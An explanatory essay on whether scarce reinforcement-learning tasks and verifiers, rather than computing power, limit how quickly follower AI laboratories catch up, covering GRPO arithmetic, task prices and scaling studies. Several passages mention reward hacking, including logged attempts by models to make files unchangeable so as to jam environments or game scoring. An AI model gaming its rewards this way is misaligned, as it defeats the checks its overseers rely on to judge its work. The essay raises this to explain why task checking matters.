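# Reinforcement-learning environments and verifiers as limits on catching up in AI

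## What reinforcement-learning environments and verifiers do

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a way of training an AI model on its own attempts. The model tries a task, a program scores the result, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. AI laboratories now use RL heavily to improve their large language models. It requires computing power ("compute") and tasks whose results can be scored. Laboratories differ a great deal in how much compute they have. If one has ten times as much as another, does a shortage of good training tasks shrink its lead?

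That depends on whether compute and tasks are what economists call complements, where each is worth little without the other, or substitutes, where one can replace the other. If they are complements, a laboratory that has run out of good tasks gains little from extra processors, whereas if they are substitutes, it can use more compute to make up for the shortage.

The leader is a laboratory at the capability frontier, and a follower is a laboratory in any country that is behind the frontier and trying to catch up. The compute ratio is the leader's computing power divided by the follower's, for the same use and period. Here the ratio is ten. The capability lag is the time the follower takes to reach a capability level the leader has already reached. A given compute ratio does not necessarily produce a given lag.

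Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Training uses compute in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Post-training is all the training that follows, including RL. Pre-training text already contains the correct answers, since the next word is on the page, but in RL someone has to supply both the tasks and the grading.

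### One training step

A training step begins with a batch of prompts. The model makes several complete attempts, called rollouts, at each prompt, and a verifier (also called a grader) scores every rollout. The software then compares the rollouts on the same prompt and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the moves in the better rollouts more likely and those in the worse ones less likely. The next batch goes to the slightly altered model. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, used 512 prompts with 16 rollouts each, or more than 8,000 rollouts per batch.

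*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of RL training, describes a coding setup that uses SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues from the code-hosting site GitHub. The model receives the description of a bug and works inside a container, a sealed copy of an operating system with no network connection, so it cannot look up the answer. It runs commands, reads the output, edits files, and eventually submits its fix. Then the project's own tests run. The reward is 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

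Spreadsheet tasks have the same structure. In *Spreadsheet-RL* (2026), each task includes a written description, a starting workbook and a finished reference workbook. The model edits the starting workbook over many steps in a real copy of Excel, and the verifier compares the result with the reference. A typical task would be to build a table of revenue by region from raw sales data.

### Environment, task, verifier

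The RL environment is the simulated setting in which the model acts, such as a repository with its operating system and tools, or a copy of a spreadsheet program. A task is one assignment in that environment, made of a prompt and a way to score the result. The verifier assigns the score. It may be a set of unit tests, a check against a known answer, or a second model that judges the result against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, often from an expert in the field.

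People in the industry use these words loosely, which can mislead. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories for the research organisation Epoch AI, found that one copy of a spreadsheet program might support hundreds of tasks. Coding environments more often hold just one task, because setting up a repository is relatively cheap. The number of environments is therefore a poor measure of how much training material a laboratory has. It also matters who else has that material, because vendors sell some environments and tasks exclusively to one laboratory and others off the shelf to several.

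Building a usable task takes more than finding a bug and some tests. *CodeMidas* (2026) describes a pipeline that removes part of a working program and asks the model to write it again. An agent first installs the software that the program depends on. The pipeline then deletes compiled files and cached copies that might still contain the missing code. The tests must fail in two runs on the incomplete program and pass in four runs on the reference solution. After that, another agent looks for anything left behind that would let it recover the solution without doing the work.

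This last check guards against reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. The logs behind *What Broke & Why* contain attempts to make files unchangeable, which can jam the environment or game the scoring. How reliable a verifier must be is a separate dispute, and the arithmetic below assumes that the verifier is right.

### When a group of rollouts teaches nothing

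Many laboratories' RL methods descend from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, introduced. GRPO has no independent standard of what a good score on a task would be. It uses the group's own average. Each rollout gets an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight rollouts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The update pushes the model towards what the two successes did. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0. The laboratory has still paid for the eight rollouts. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that such a group contributes no gradient, except through a penalty that some versions add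 to keep the model close to an earlier copy of itself.

How often does this happen? Let p be the model's chance of success on one rollout, which the pass rate (the share of rollouts that the verifier scores as successful) estimates. With n independent rollouts, the chance that all succeed is p^n and the chance that all fail is (1 − p)^n. What remains is the chance of a mixed, and therefore informative, group:

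1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* that this quantity peaks at a pass rate of 50%. Away from the peak, it depends heavily on how many rollouts one can run.

| Pass rate | 8 rollouts | 64 rollouts | 640 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% | 47% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

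The third column uses ten times as much compute on a single task as the second. The extra compute modestly improves the chance of an informative group on a task with a 2% pass rate, from good to nearly certain, but raises it from 6% to 47% on a task with a 0.1% pass rate. It doesn't help if the task is impossible or the verifier rejects every correct answer.

So extra compute can rescue a badly calibrated task, but inefficiently. With the 640 rollouts on the 0.1% task, the laboratory still has less than an even chance of getting a single informative group. The same number spread over ten tasks with a 2% pass rate would yield about seven. A leader with poor tasks can therefore use extra compute to get some of the informative groups that a follower with good tasks gets with much less.

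The formula gives the chance that a group carries some signal, but not how strong or useful that signal is. It also assumes all-or-nothing rewards. *From Imitation to Reward Discovery* (2026) notes that when a verifier gives partial credit, rollouts can earn different scores even if none of them fully succeeds, so the group still provides a signal. This requires someone to design the partial credit.

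### Keeping tasks at the right difficulty

People who buy and build tasks favor thresholds close to those implied by the formula. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a minimum pass rate of 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. A task the model never solves may also be broken, and one founder wanted a second person to solve such a task blind before trusting it. Another interviewee preferred a mix of tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because the impossible ones become learnable as the model improves. A laboratory might discard a task with a pass rate of around 70%. The formula alone doesn't justify this, since even eight rollouts at that rate produce both successes and failures 94% of the time. The reason is presumably that the model can learn more from harder tasks.

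Even with this care, a lot of compute is wasted. Zhu and colleagues trained two mid-sized models on coding tasks, with eight rollouts per task and 64 tasks per batch. In their baseline runs, only about 26 groups per batch passed the filter for the smaller model and about 31 for the larger, so more than half of the groups, all made up of long, compute-heavy rollouts, provided no training signal. To reduce this waste, they replayed the opening of a successful rollout as a head start on tasks that the model mostly failed, and the opening of a failed rollout as a handicap on tasks that it mostly passed. The smaller model then reached the baseline's best level in half the time. However, the head start requires at least one successful rollout to copy, so it can't help with a task that the model fails in all eight attempts.

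A cruder remedy is to discard the useless groups and keep sampling until the batch is full. *DAPO* does this, and adding it as the last of several changes raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 42 to 50. But *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that this method used substantially more compute and that, after a certain point, training went better without it. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that it discards the hard tasks, which limits training to problems of medium difficulty.

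The alternative is to use more rollouts on the hard tasks. Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training*, report that a small model needed at least eight rollouts to get its first correct answer on more than 28% of the problems in a standard mathematics training set. They keep the total number of rollouts fixed and move some from easier problems to harder ones. In *Where to Spend Rollouts* (2026), problems without a single early success received 104 extra rollouts on average and ended up with 3.6 correct ones, or roughly 29 extra rollouts for each correct answer. That may be tolerable when each rollout is one short response to a mathematics problem, but it is much less so when each is an hour of simulated office work.

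In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) tried to count how many informative groups a model needs to learn a new skill. They trained tiny models on text puzzles in which the usual tool sometimes stops working and the model has to switch to another. When the right switch was rare, a run nearly always learned it for every rule or for none. The expected number of groups with at least one successful switch predicted the outcome. A run had a 10% chance of learning the switch when about 10 such groups were expected, a 50% chance at 35, and a 90% chance at 80.

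Two results bear directly on the trade between compute and tasks. Showing the model the same 400 problems eight times instead of once raised successful runs from 1 in 10 to 10 in 10, so repetition partly made up for a lack of fresh problems. And no run learned one particular switch on the normal budget, but 15 of 20 runs learned it on four to eight times that budget. By the same count, a switch ten times rarer still would need about 40 times the normal budget for even odds of being learned. These models had at most 85 million parameters and were trained in a world of keys and chests, so the figure of 35 won't carry over to a frontier model, though the logic of counting successes might.

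A task's difficulty also depends on which model attempts it and how long its answers can be. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) gave a stronger model 15,470 problems that another model had not always solved, and 32.3% moved between the categories "never solved", "sometimes solved" and "always solved". Raising the stronger model's answer limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens (word fragments) cut the share of hard problems from 33.1% to 10.6%. Tasks that suit a follower's model may therefore be too easy for the leader's, and tasks that suit the leader's may be too hard for the follower's. *DAPO* found that the share of prompts the model answered correctly every time kept rising during training, so a fixed set of tasks also becomes less useful as the model improves.

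### How the supply question arose

Concern about environments predates the industry that sells them. In *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that people who forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI) focused on compute and algorithms and gave too little attention to the environments in which models train. He set out two hypotheses. On the "easy paths" hypothesis, many environments would lead a sufficiently capable model to general intelligence. On the "hard paths" hypothesis, such environments are rare, and most training leaves a model stuck with narrow skills. He took the second seriously because researchers had expected chess, Go and StarCraft to require general intelligence, but the programs that succeeded at them had only narrow skills.

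In the comments on *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern replied that environments were not the bottleneck. Gwern argued that the lack of a simulator had never kept anyone from solving Go, and that a larger set of Atari games would hardly have helped when programs still struggled with some of those in the standard test set. Collecting the text was not the hard part of building GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Gwern also argued that in RL, more compute produces more data, and questioned whether laboratories would ever have so many processors that their main problem was thinking of hard enough tasks.

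Ngo conceded that the case for environments being a bottleneck at the time was much weaker than the case for the coming decades. But he said that if the field had 10,000 times the compute and algorithms ten years more advanced, and nobody would know what to train on, environments would be the bottleneck. He also agreed that GPT-3 had made the environment look less important than he had thought.

Gwern's equation of compute with data works well for Go, where the rules serve as the verifier and every game is a new exercise. It works less well for a spreadsheet assignment, because more compute produces more rollouts on the same assignment, while a person or a model still has to write each new assignment.

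That difference began to matter in September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, a model trained with large-scale RL to reason before answering. o1 solved 74% of the problems in a high-school mathematics competition on the first attempt, compared with 12% for its predecessor, GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that performance kept improving with more RL compute and that the constraints on scaling the method "differ substantially" from those of pre-training, but it did not specify those constraints.

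Barber and Denain say the present wave of RL began with that model, which was trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Laboratories have since moved on to office software and longer assignments. Someone must first build the environment and the scoring for these, which usually costs hundreds of dollars or more per task. Ngo had asked what kind of environment could produce general intelligence, but the laboratories have the more mundane question of how many sound tasks they can get that are neither too easy nor too hard for their models to learn from.

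## The case that tasks, not computing power, are the scarce input

Laboratories could take the text for pre-training from the internet, but there is no comparable stock of RL tasks. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an article for the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) write that most RL tasks have to be built from scratch, which can take a lot of labour. A laboratory with enough money can order processors from an industry that already makes them in bulk, but it can't order good tasks in the same way.

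Barber and Denain concluded from their interviews that making tasks and environments had become a key bottleneck, and that laboratories adding compute without them risk wasting much of that compute. They cite the AI researcher Kevin Lu, who has argued that scaling up environments is one of the main challenges for continued progress.

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025), an earlier SemiAnalysis article, illustrates the scarcity of suitable tasks with Qwen-3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. One stage of its RL training used fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs and still improved the model noticeably. But Alibaba's researchers had to find questions that were not used in the preceding phase of training, covered a broad range of subjects, and were as hard as possible while still within the model's ability. Selecting them also took substantial compute, so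 the example shows that a few well-chosen tasks can improve a model, but not that RL needs little compute.

Cursor and Windsurf, which make programming tools, have data on how their customers work. Kourabi and Patel say this data let both companies post-train competitive models without a large laboratory's resources. Post-training starts from an existing model, though, so someone has already paid for the pre-training.

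Neither example shows that compute is unimportant. Kourabi and Patel themselves attribute 18 months of improvement in OpenAI's models to post-training and more RL compute, while the base model, GPT-4o, stayed the same.

### Mechanize's calculation

Mechanize, a start-up that builds RL environments for software engineering, has made the most explicit attempt to quantify the value of good tasks. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) asked how much a laboratory should be willing to pay for one task. A fixed budget can buy a few tasks that engineers write by hand or many that a program generates. The generated tasks are less varied and give weaker reward signals. The right choice depends on how much compute the laboratory will later spend on each task.

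They began with the length of a rollout. On SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the GitHub bug-fixing tasks, a transcript ran to about 20,000 tokens. In their experience, frontier RL tasks already averaged around 100,000. Epoch AI had observed that transcripts were growing about fivefold a year, so they projected 500,000 tokens a year later. They took 64 rollouts per task, the group size they gave for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, and a price of $15 per million output tokens, which was what xAI charged for its Grok 4 model. That gives:

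500,000 tokens × 64 rollouts × $15 per million tokens = $480

This is the compute cost of using one task in one training run. Laboratories usually use a task several times, in experiments and in the final run, and five uses cost $2,400.

The price of Grok 4 stands in for the opportunity cost of compute, which is the money a laboratory gives up when it uses its processors for training instead of selling the model's output.

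A laboratory that will spend $2,400 on compute to run a task has little reason to save money by buying a bad task for $100. If a better version costs $1,000, the total cost per task rises from $2,500 to $3,400, so the better version is worth buying if the model learns at least 36% more from it. If the compute cost only $240, the total would rise from $340 to $1,240, and the model would have to learn more than three and a half times as much. The case for expensive tasks therefore depends heavily on the compute estimate.

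Erdil and colleagues treated tasks and compute as complements and expected spending on both to rise in proportion, per task as well as in total. In August 2025, with rollouts of 100,000 tokens, the compute for using a task five times already cost $480, and they thought it inefficient to pay much less than about $500 for the task itself. They predicted that laboratories would be paying a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. They also expected laboratories to replace generated tasks and low-paid contract work with full-time experts, who would spend months building up knowledge of a field and writing tasks one by one.

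All of this concerns what a task is worth to the buyer. Showing that tasks are scarce requires evidence about supply, since a laboratory might be willing to pay $2,400 for a task that vendors can supply in any quantity for $200.

### How sensitive the estimate is

Mechanize sells the product its post urges laboratories to spend more on, and the post ends with a recruitment notice. But anyone can redo its arithmetic. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others.

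| Assumption | One run | Five uses |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanize's projection | $480 | $2,400 |
| 100,000 tokens per rollout | $96 | $480 |
| 16 rollouts per task, as in *DAPO* | $120 | $600 |
| $5 per million tokens | $160 | $800 |
| $30 per million tokens | $960 | $4,800 |
| $1.20 per million tokens | $38 | $192 |

The price is the weakest of these assumptions. An API price, which developers pay to use a model through their own software, includes the seller's margin and responds to competition. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, lists $30 per million output tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, both well above Mechanize's $15. But OpenAI cut the price of a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, from $6 to $1.20 about five weeks after announcing the model. The cost of running Luna is very unlikely to have fallen by 80% in that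 time. Woolf observes that at the old price, Luna would have offered less quality for the money than DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

The opportunity-cost argument also assumes that the laboratory could have sold the processor time. Patel and Kourabi report that at least one laboratory generates training data on machines it keeps for peak customer demand, which would otherwise be underused. That laboratory gives up almost no revenue by doing so. Part of a transcript is also text that the model reads, such as file contents and test results, and sellers charge a lower rate for this than for text the model writes.

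Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave a much lower estimate of $10 to $1,000 for the compute used in RL on a hard software engineering task, based on 100 to 1,000 rollouts at $0.10 to $1 each. His rollout counts are consistent with Mechanize's, since 64 rollouts over five uses make 320. The two estimates differ on the cost of a rollout, which Mechanize's figures imply is $7.50. Greenblatt expected a lower average because laboratories also train on many smaller tasks, and he thought the margin in API prices could easily account for a factor of three. He saw a smaller gap between the estimates for the hardest software tasks, where transcripts can run to millions of tokens. He agreed with the direction of Mechanize's argument but thought it overstated what would be spent on the average environment a year later, perhaps by ten times or more.

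Kourabi and Patel go further and call the cost of attempting and grading a coding task 64 times "trivial", although they are comparing it with a laboratory experiment in biology. Together, these estimates suggest that a typical task probably uses tens or hundreds of dollars of compute, and that only long, difficult ones reach Mechanize's thousands. If a task uses a few hundred dollars of compute, an AI lab still has good reason to avoid the cheapest tasks, but much less reason to pay several thousand dollars for an ordinary one.

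### What laboratories pay for tasks and environments

The best public evidence on prices comes from Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people, nine on calls and nine in writing. Four other people checked the findings. Some interviewees worked at neolabs, the industry's term for newer, smaller laboratories. The interviewees took part anonymously, and those who sell environments have a reason to describe the work as difficult, but buyers and sellers gave similar answers on prices.

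Several interviewees put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, and a neolab researcher confirmed that range. One founder had mostly seen prices within it but said that $20,000 would be "rare but possible", a figure that came up for especially complex software engineering tasks.

Environments have separate prices. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and Kourabi and Patel say OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as the workplace messaging program Slack. Exclusive rights cost more.

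The cost of each task should include a share of the environment's price. If a laboratory uses a $300,000 copy of Slack for 100 tasks, the environment adds $3,000 to the cost of each task, but with 500 tasks it adds $600. It is unclear how much of this the interviewees' quoted task prices already include.

One neolab researcher had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000, and a founder said they often reach seven figures a quarter. At $1,000 per task, a $400,000 contract buys 400 tasks. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub, according to Kourabi and Patel. Commissioning that many at $1,000 each would cost about $25 million, which helps explain the interest in automated pipelines.

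### Whether the forecast came true

Mechanize's year ended in August 2026. The usual price range still topped out at $2,000 per task when Barber and Denain published their interviews, about halfway through that year. No newer price per task appears to be public. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026), which argues for restricting sales to Chinese laboratories, was still relying on Epoch's prices in September 2026. Laboratories have certainly paid a few thousand dollars for some tasks, especially if one counts the environment's share, but there is no good evidence that this has become the normal price.

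The tasks seem to be getting more elaborate. Inc. Russia profiles Halluminate, a nine-person San Francisco company that builds environments for finance. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, says that four of the five big American laboratories with closed models are paying customers and that annualised revenue has passed $50 million. In August 2026 the company published a test of 88 tasks that deal professionals had written from real private-equity transactions. In one, the model has to amend a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and the minutes of four meetings. The terms of the deal keep changing, so the model must work out which instructions are the latest. The best average score was 51%. Such tasks are close to the kind Erdil and colleagues had in mind, though the test doesn't show their price.

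Estimates of total spending are too far apart to settle the question. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by Wing VC, an investor in the industry, puts Anthropic's actual spending on coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions a year, with three- to fivefold growth likely into 2026, which would still be well short of $1 billion. *The data industry is still immature* gives a second-hand figure of more than $1 million per environment for Anthropic and OpenAI, and hundreds of millions a year in total. Another summary of what seems to be the same account gives $10 million per environment, so neither figure deserves much weight.

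Even the largest of these sums is small compared with spending on compute. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Spending $1 billion a year on environments would equal about 6% of that figure, annualized. The comparison is rough because the compute figure also covers pre-training and serving customers.

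If tasks are what hold laboratories back, why don't they spend more on them? Tasks may be less of a constraint than their sellers believe. Greenblatt gave another explanation when he expected spending on environments to be about a tenth of spending on RL compute, because an industrial process for buying more compute already exists, whereas it is hard to increase spending on environments quickly and still get good ones.

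### Why money buys supply slowly

One founder told Barber and Denain that the company's revenue was limited only by how hard it was to make more tasks of the required quality, which implies that customers were ready to buy more than it could produce.

To make a professional task, engineers build the environment, and then doctors, lawyers or bankers design the assignment, write the expected solution and specify how to score it. Kourabi and Patel say that contracts with these experts typically last at least a quarter. Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* includes a vendor's account of making a legal environment. Lawyers from large firms wrote up a scenario from a project they had worked on and outlined its messages, emails and files, including the file sizes. Models then helped fill in the contents. Dagher reports that Mercor, one of the largest vendors,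 had 256 professionals spend five to ten days building simulated firms for a recent test suite. If each of them worked that long, the suite took between 1,280 and 2,560 working days.

Barber and Denain's interviewees said that managing experts and checking their work was much harder than finding them, and that few people could oversee the process well. A neolab researcher pointed out that paying contractors does not ensure that they care about the result, and that someone has to make sure they aren't using a language model to write the tasks. The laboratory wants to teach its model something it can't yet do, but a task written by a language model may be one that the laboratory's model already solves, or may have a wrong answer key.

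Checking tasks also takes skilled people's time, beyond what they spend on blind solves of the hardest ones. One founder said that removing opportunities for reward hacking takes many rounds of revision. Expertise in the subject isn't enough, either. One neolab researcher thought that a heavy user of coding agents might be better than an AI researcher at judging what the models can't quite do. Another suggested that the best people for the job were those who had created benchmarks that other people use.

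A laboratory gains little by accepting worse tasks. One laboratory researcher complained to Barber and Denain about the many useless environments that developers produce by having a model throw together a buggy copy of a website. Dagher quotes Auriel Wright, a former RL researcher at Google, as saying that broken environments "will make our models worse", and adds that the laboratory then has to throw the training run away. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* describes environments whose first versions have bugs and rubrics that reward the wrong behaviour, and buyers who waste time and money on "RL slop". The cost of a bad task includes everything the laboratory spends on running it. This is Mechanize's argument, and it holds here even if the compute bill is much smaller than $2,400.

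Sound tasks also need good software to run on. Patel and Kourabi note that an environment has to respond quickly, recover from crashes and handle many rollouts at once. Otherwise the model spends much of each rollout waiting to take its next step.

All this takes time. Scale AI's *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data*, a sales page from one of the older data vendors, advertises ready-made sets "within weeks rather than quarters", which suggests that custom ones take quarters. Meanwhile, existing tasks lose value as models improve. Wu estimates that the complexity of environments has to double every six to eight months to keep advancing frontier models, or grow roughly three- to fourfold a year. He has an interest in customers believing this, but *DAPO*'s fixed set of tasks also became less useful during training. The software lasts longer, since Kourabi and Patel say that laboratories buy a website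 copy once and reuse it for later models, so they mostly need to replace the assignments.

The limit is hardest to overcome when the score comes from a physical experiment. A single biology experiment can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars and take hours, according to Kourabi and Patel, and many take days. More processors won't make cells grow faster. Zhan, a venture capitalist, nevertheless argues in *The RL Environment Land Grab* that real-world measurements are a more durable training signal, because people who build simulated environments leave loopholes that models can exploit. Kourabi and Patel also expect large gains from RL in science. If they are right, some of the most valuable future tasks will be among the slowest to produce.

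In software, however, money has increased supply faster than the interviews might suggest. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments, almost all with fewer than 20 employees. A Scale AI executive told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that RL had grown from less than a quarter of the company's training work to more than half in six months. Halluminate, which started in 2024, reached its claimed $50 million in about two years.

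Dagher reports that vendors also now use frontier models to generate data and judge other models' attempts, and that Mercor's chief executive says the company spends more on tokens than on its employees as a result. The comparison probably leaves out the contractors who write many of the tasks, so it doesn't mean that models do most of the work. But the larger the share of a task's cost that goes to tokens, the harder it is to treat tasks and compute as separate inputs.

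## The case that computing power still sets the gap

Good tasks can be scarce without changing who is ahead. Ryan Greenblatt gave one reason to think so in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). He argued that companies had been improving their RL environments all along, and that this had probably driven a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. He was answering people who thought companies had so far spent their RL compute on poor environments and expected capabilities to jump once they got good ones.

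He argued that a steady trend consists of many hard-won advances, each of which looks to the people working on it as if it should break the trend. Without these advances, progress would have slowed. Better environments therefore help keep progress on trend, and they are no reason to expect the trend to break. He still expected them to matter a good deal over the following year or two, though probably less than some other factors.

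Greenblatt also roughly estimated that a fourfold gain in effective compute (compute adjusted for how well a laboratory uses it) produces only about half a year of progress. At that rate, better environments would have to be equivalent to a sixteenfold increase in compute to bring capabilities forward by a year.

A clear acceleration caused by better environments would refute Greenblatt. It would require that companies have so far missed most of the value of good environments, and that environments are a much better use of money than whatever the companies cut to pay for them. Greenblatt thought this possible but saw little public evidence for it. A sudden breakthrough in making environments would also refute him. He counted perhaps two breakthroughs in 20 years that had massively broken the trend: deep learning at scale and, less certainly, generative pre-training.

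However, the argument is about the pace of the field and has little bearing on the gap between laboratories. If better environments helped keep the leader on trend, a follower that can't get them should fall behind for that reason alone. Greenblatt gives good reasons to doubt a leap in progress, but linking the capability lag to compute requires another argument.

### Who gains from greater efficiency

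Anson Ho made that argument in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026). He noted that Anthropic had spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese laboratories MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A follower in that position could compensate by using its compute more efficiently only if the efficiency gain helped it more than the leader. If a technique triples what every laboratory gets from a processor, a tenfold gap remains tenfold. To close that gap, the technique would have to help the follower ten times as much as the leader.

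Ho doubted that followers could catch up by inventing better algorithms. Testing algorithms takes compute, and some algorithms bring larger gains at larger scale, both of which favour the leader. Copying the leader's methods helps followers more, but the leader can also copy theirs, especially when they publish their models. Followers also need a new training run to use a copied method, and the leader continues to improve during that time.

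The partial exception is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It helps followers more than the leader, which has no stronger model to learn from. Ho's evidence was patchy. One example was Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed the best open models of its size with one-sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training process. He guessed that distillation could narrow a tenfold gap severalfold but not close it. He also thought followers would still need their own RL and their own environments, since a model learns to reason across many settings largely through its own trial and error.

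Ho did not apply his test to environments, but it is easy to apply. An off-the-shelf environment improves both the leader's and the follower's models, and the leader can run more rollouts in it. An exclusive environment is likely to go to the laboratory that can pay more. A purchase helps the follower more than the leader when the leader already has an equivalent environment, but such purchases help the follower catch up only as far as the leader's existing collection would take it.

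The test is weak here because it treats every improvement as a multiplier on compute, while a shortage of tasks may limit what any amount of compute can achieve. If two laboratories' models have learned all they can from the same tasks, the laboratory with ten times the processors has no advantage left on those tasks, and the follower has caught up without any special efficiency. So it matters how close laboratories are to that point and what else they can do with more compute.

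### Compute outside the final training run

The rollouts in the final run are the most visible use of compute in RL, and the amount they use has risen fast. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) cites a more than tenfold increase in RL compute from OpenAI's o1 to its successor o3. xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

But laboratories, including MiniMax and Zhipu, spend most of their compute on experiments, according to Ho. RL adds to the compute they need because nobody can tell just by reading a task how much a model will learn from it. A laboratory has to train on different sets of tasks and compare the results. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how much compute a careful comparison takes, even with small models. Each setting that varied the number of environments or tasks used 256,000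 pairings of a task with an environment and eight rollouts per pairing, or about two million rollouts.

Small experiments can also mislead. Khatri and colleagues found that some methods that looked better with little compute fell behind with more. Their study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour), and the largest run took 100,000. At least three-quarters of the compute went on other runs, most of them to find out which method to use. A leader has the compute to run many more such comparisons than a follower, including tests of which environments are worth buying.

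The compute used to train the base model, before RL begins, also affects what RL can achieve. Khatri and colleagues applied the same training method to a model with 8 billion parameters and to Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model from Meta that uses 17 billion of its parameters at a time. Scout outperformed the smaller model with one-sixth as much RL compute. A laboratory with a better base model can therefore get better results from the same tasks. A follower can avoid some of this training by starting from a model that someone else has published, if a strong enough one is available.

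### What the scaling studies found

Khatri and colleagues wanted to know whether the results of a long RL run are predictable from its early stages. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 mathematics problems, going through the set repeatedly, and tested it every 100 steps on 1,000 problems they had held back. The results fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

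Here R is the pass rate after an amount of RL compute C, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the curve's ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In their largest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the results over the next 50,000. The ceiling for their best method was a pass rate of about 61%, with a margin of two percentage points between repeated runs.

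In one set of experiments, B was about 2 for this method. With that value, a laboratory at C_mid has made 50% of the possible gain, and a laboratory with ten times as much compute has made 99%. If both then increase their compute tenfold, the follower reaches 99% and the leader can gain only about one more percentage point. The leader still has ten times as much compute, but its lead has shrunk from 49 percentage points to about one.

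More compute can raise the ceiling, so the ceiling is weaker evidence than it looks against the view that compute sets the gap. It rose when Khatri and colleagues used a larger model, when they let the model write longer answers (up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000), and when they put more problems in each batch. All of these require more compute. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, which has little to do with compute, also raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in an earlier version of the method. A leader that has exhausted a set of tasks with one model can therefore return to those tasks with a bigger model and longer answers.

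The study shows that compute keeps producing gains for a long time on a fixed set of tasks. It does not test whether environments are scarce or show how much a larger or more varied set would have added, because extra compute always meant more passes over the same problems.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the curve usually flattens only late in training, far beyond what most laboratories with limited compute can reach. Before then, it works about as well to assume that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the score. Predictions up to twice the compute were reliable in mathematics but less so in coding and planning, where training was noisier. If laboratories are still on this part of the curve, a tenfold lead in compute still gives the same advantage in score. But the leaders have the most compute, so they will reach the flat part first on any given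 set of tasks.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) come closer to addressing the supply of problems in *IsoCompute Playbook* because they varied the number of problems. They used about 120,000 GPU-hours on three small base models to study how best to divide a budget of rollouts, which is the number of problems per batch times the rollouts per problem times the number of training steps. The best number of rollouts per problem grew with the budget, so extra compute was useful even without new problems.

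The best number of rollouts per problem eventually stopped growing. With 6,000 fairly easy problems, 512 rollouts per problem gave the best results at high budgets, and even 2,048 gave no further improvement. With only 500 problems, the best number was 256, and at 512 the model overfitted, getting better at the training problems and worse at new ones. Cheng and colleagues compare this with pre-training, where a larger model also needs more data. On hard problems the limit came sooner, because large groups of rollouts spent many of them on problems that the model never solved. Smaller groups worked better, with more training steps on the problems it sometimes got right.

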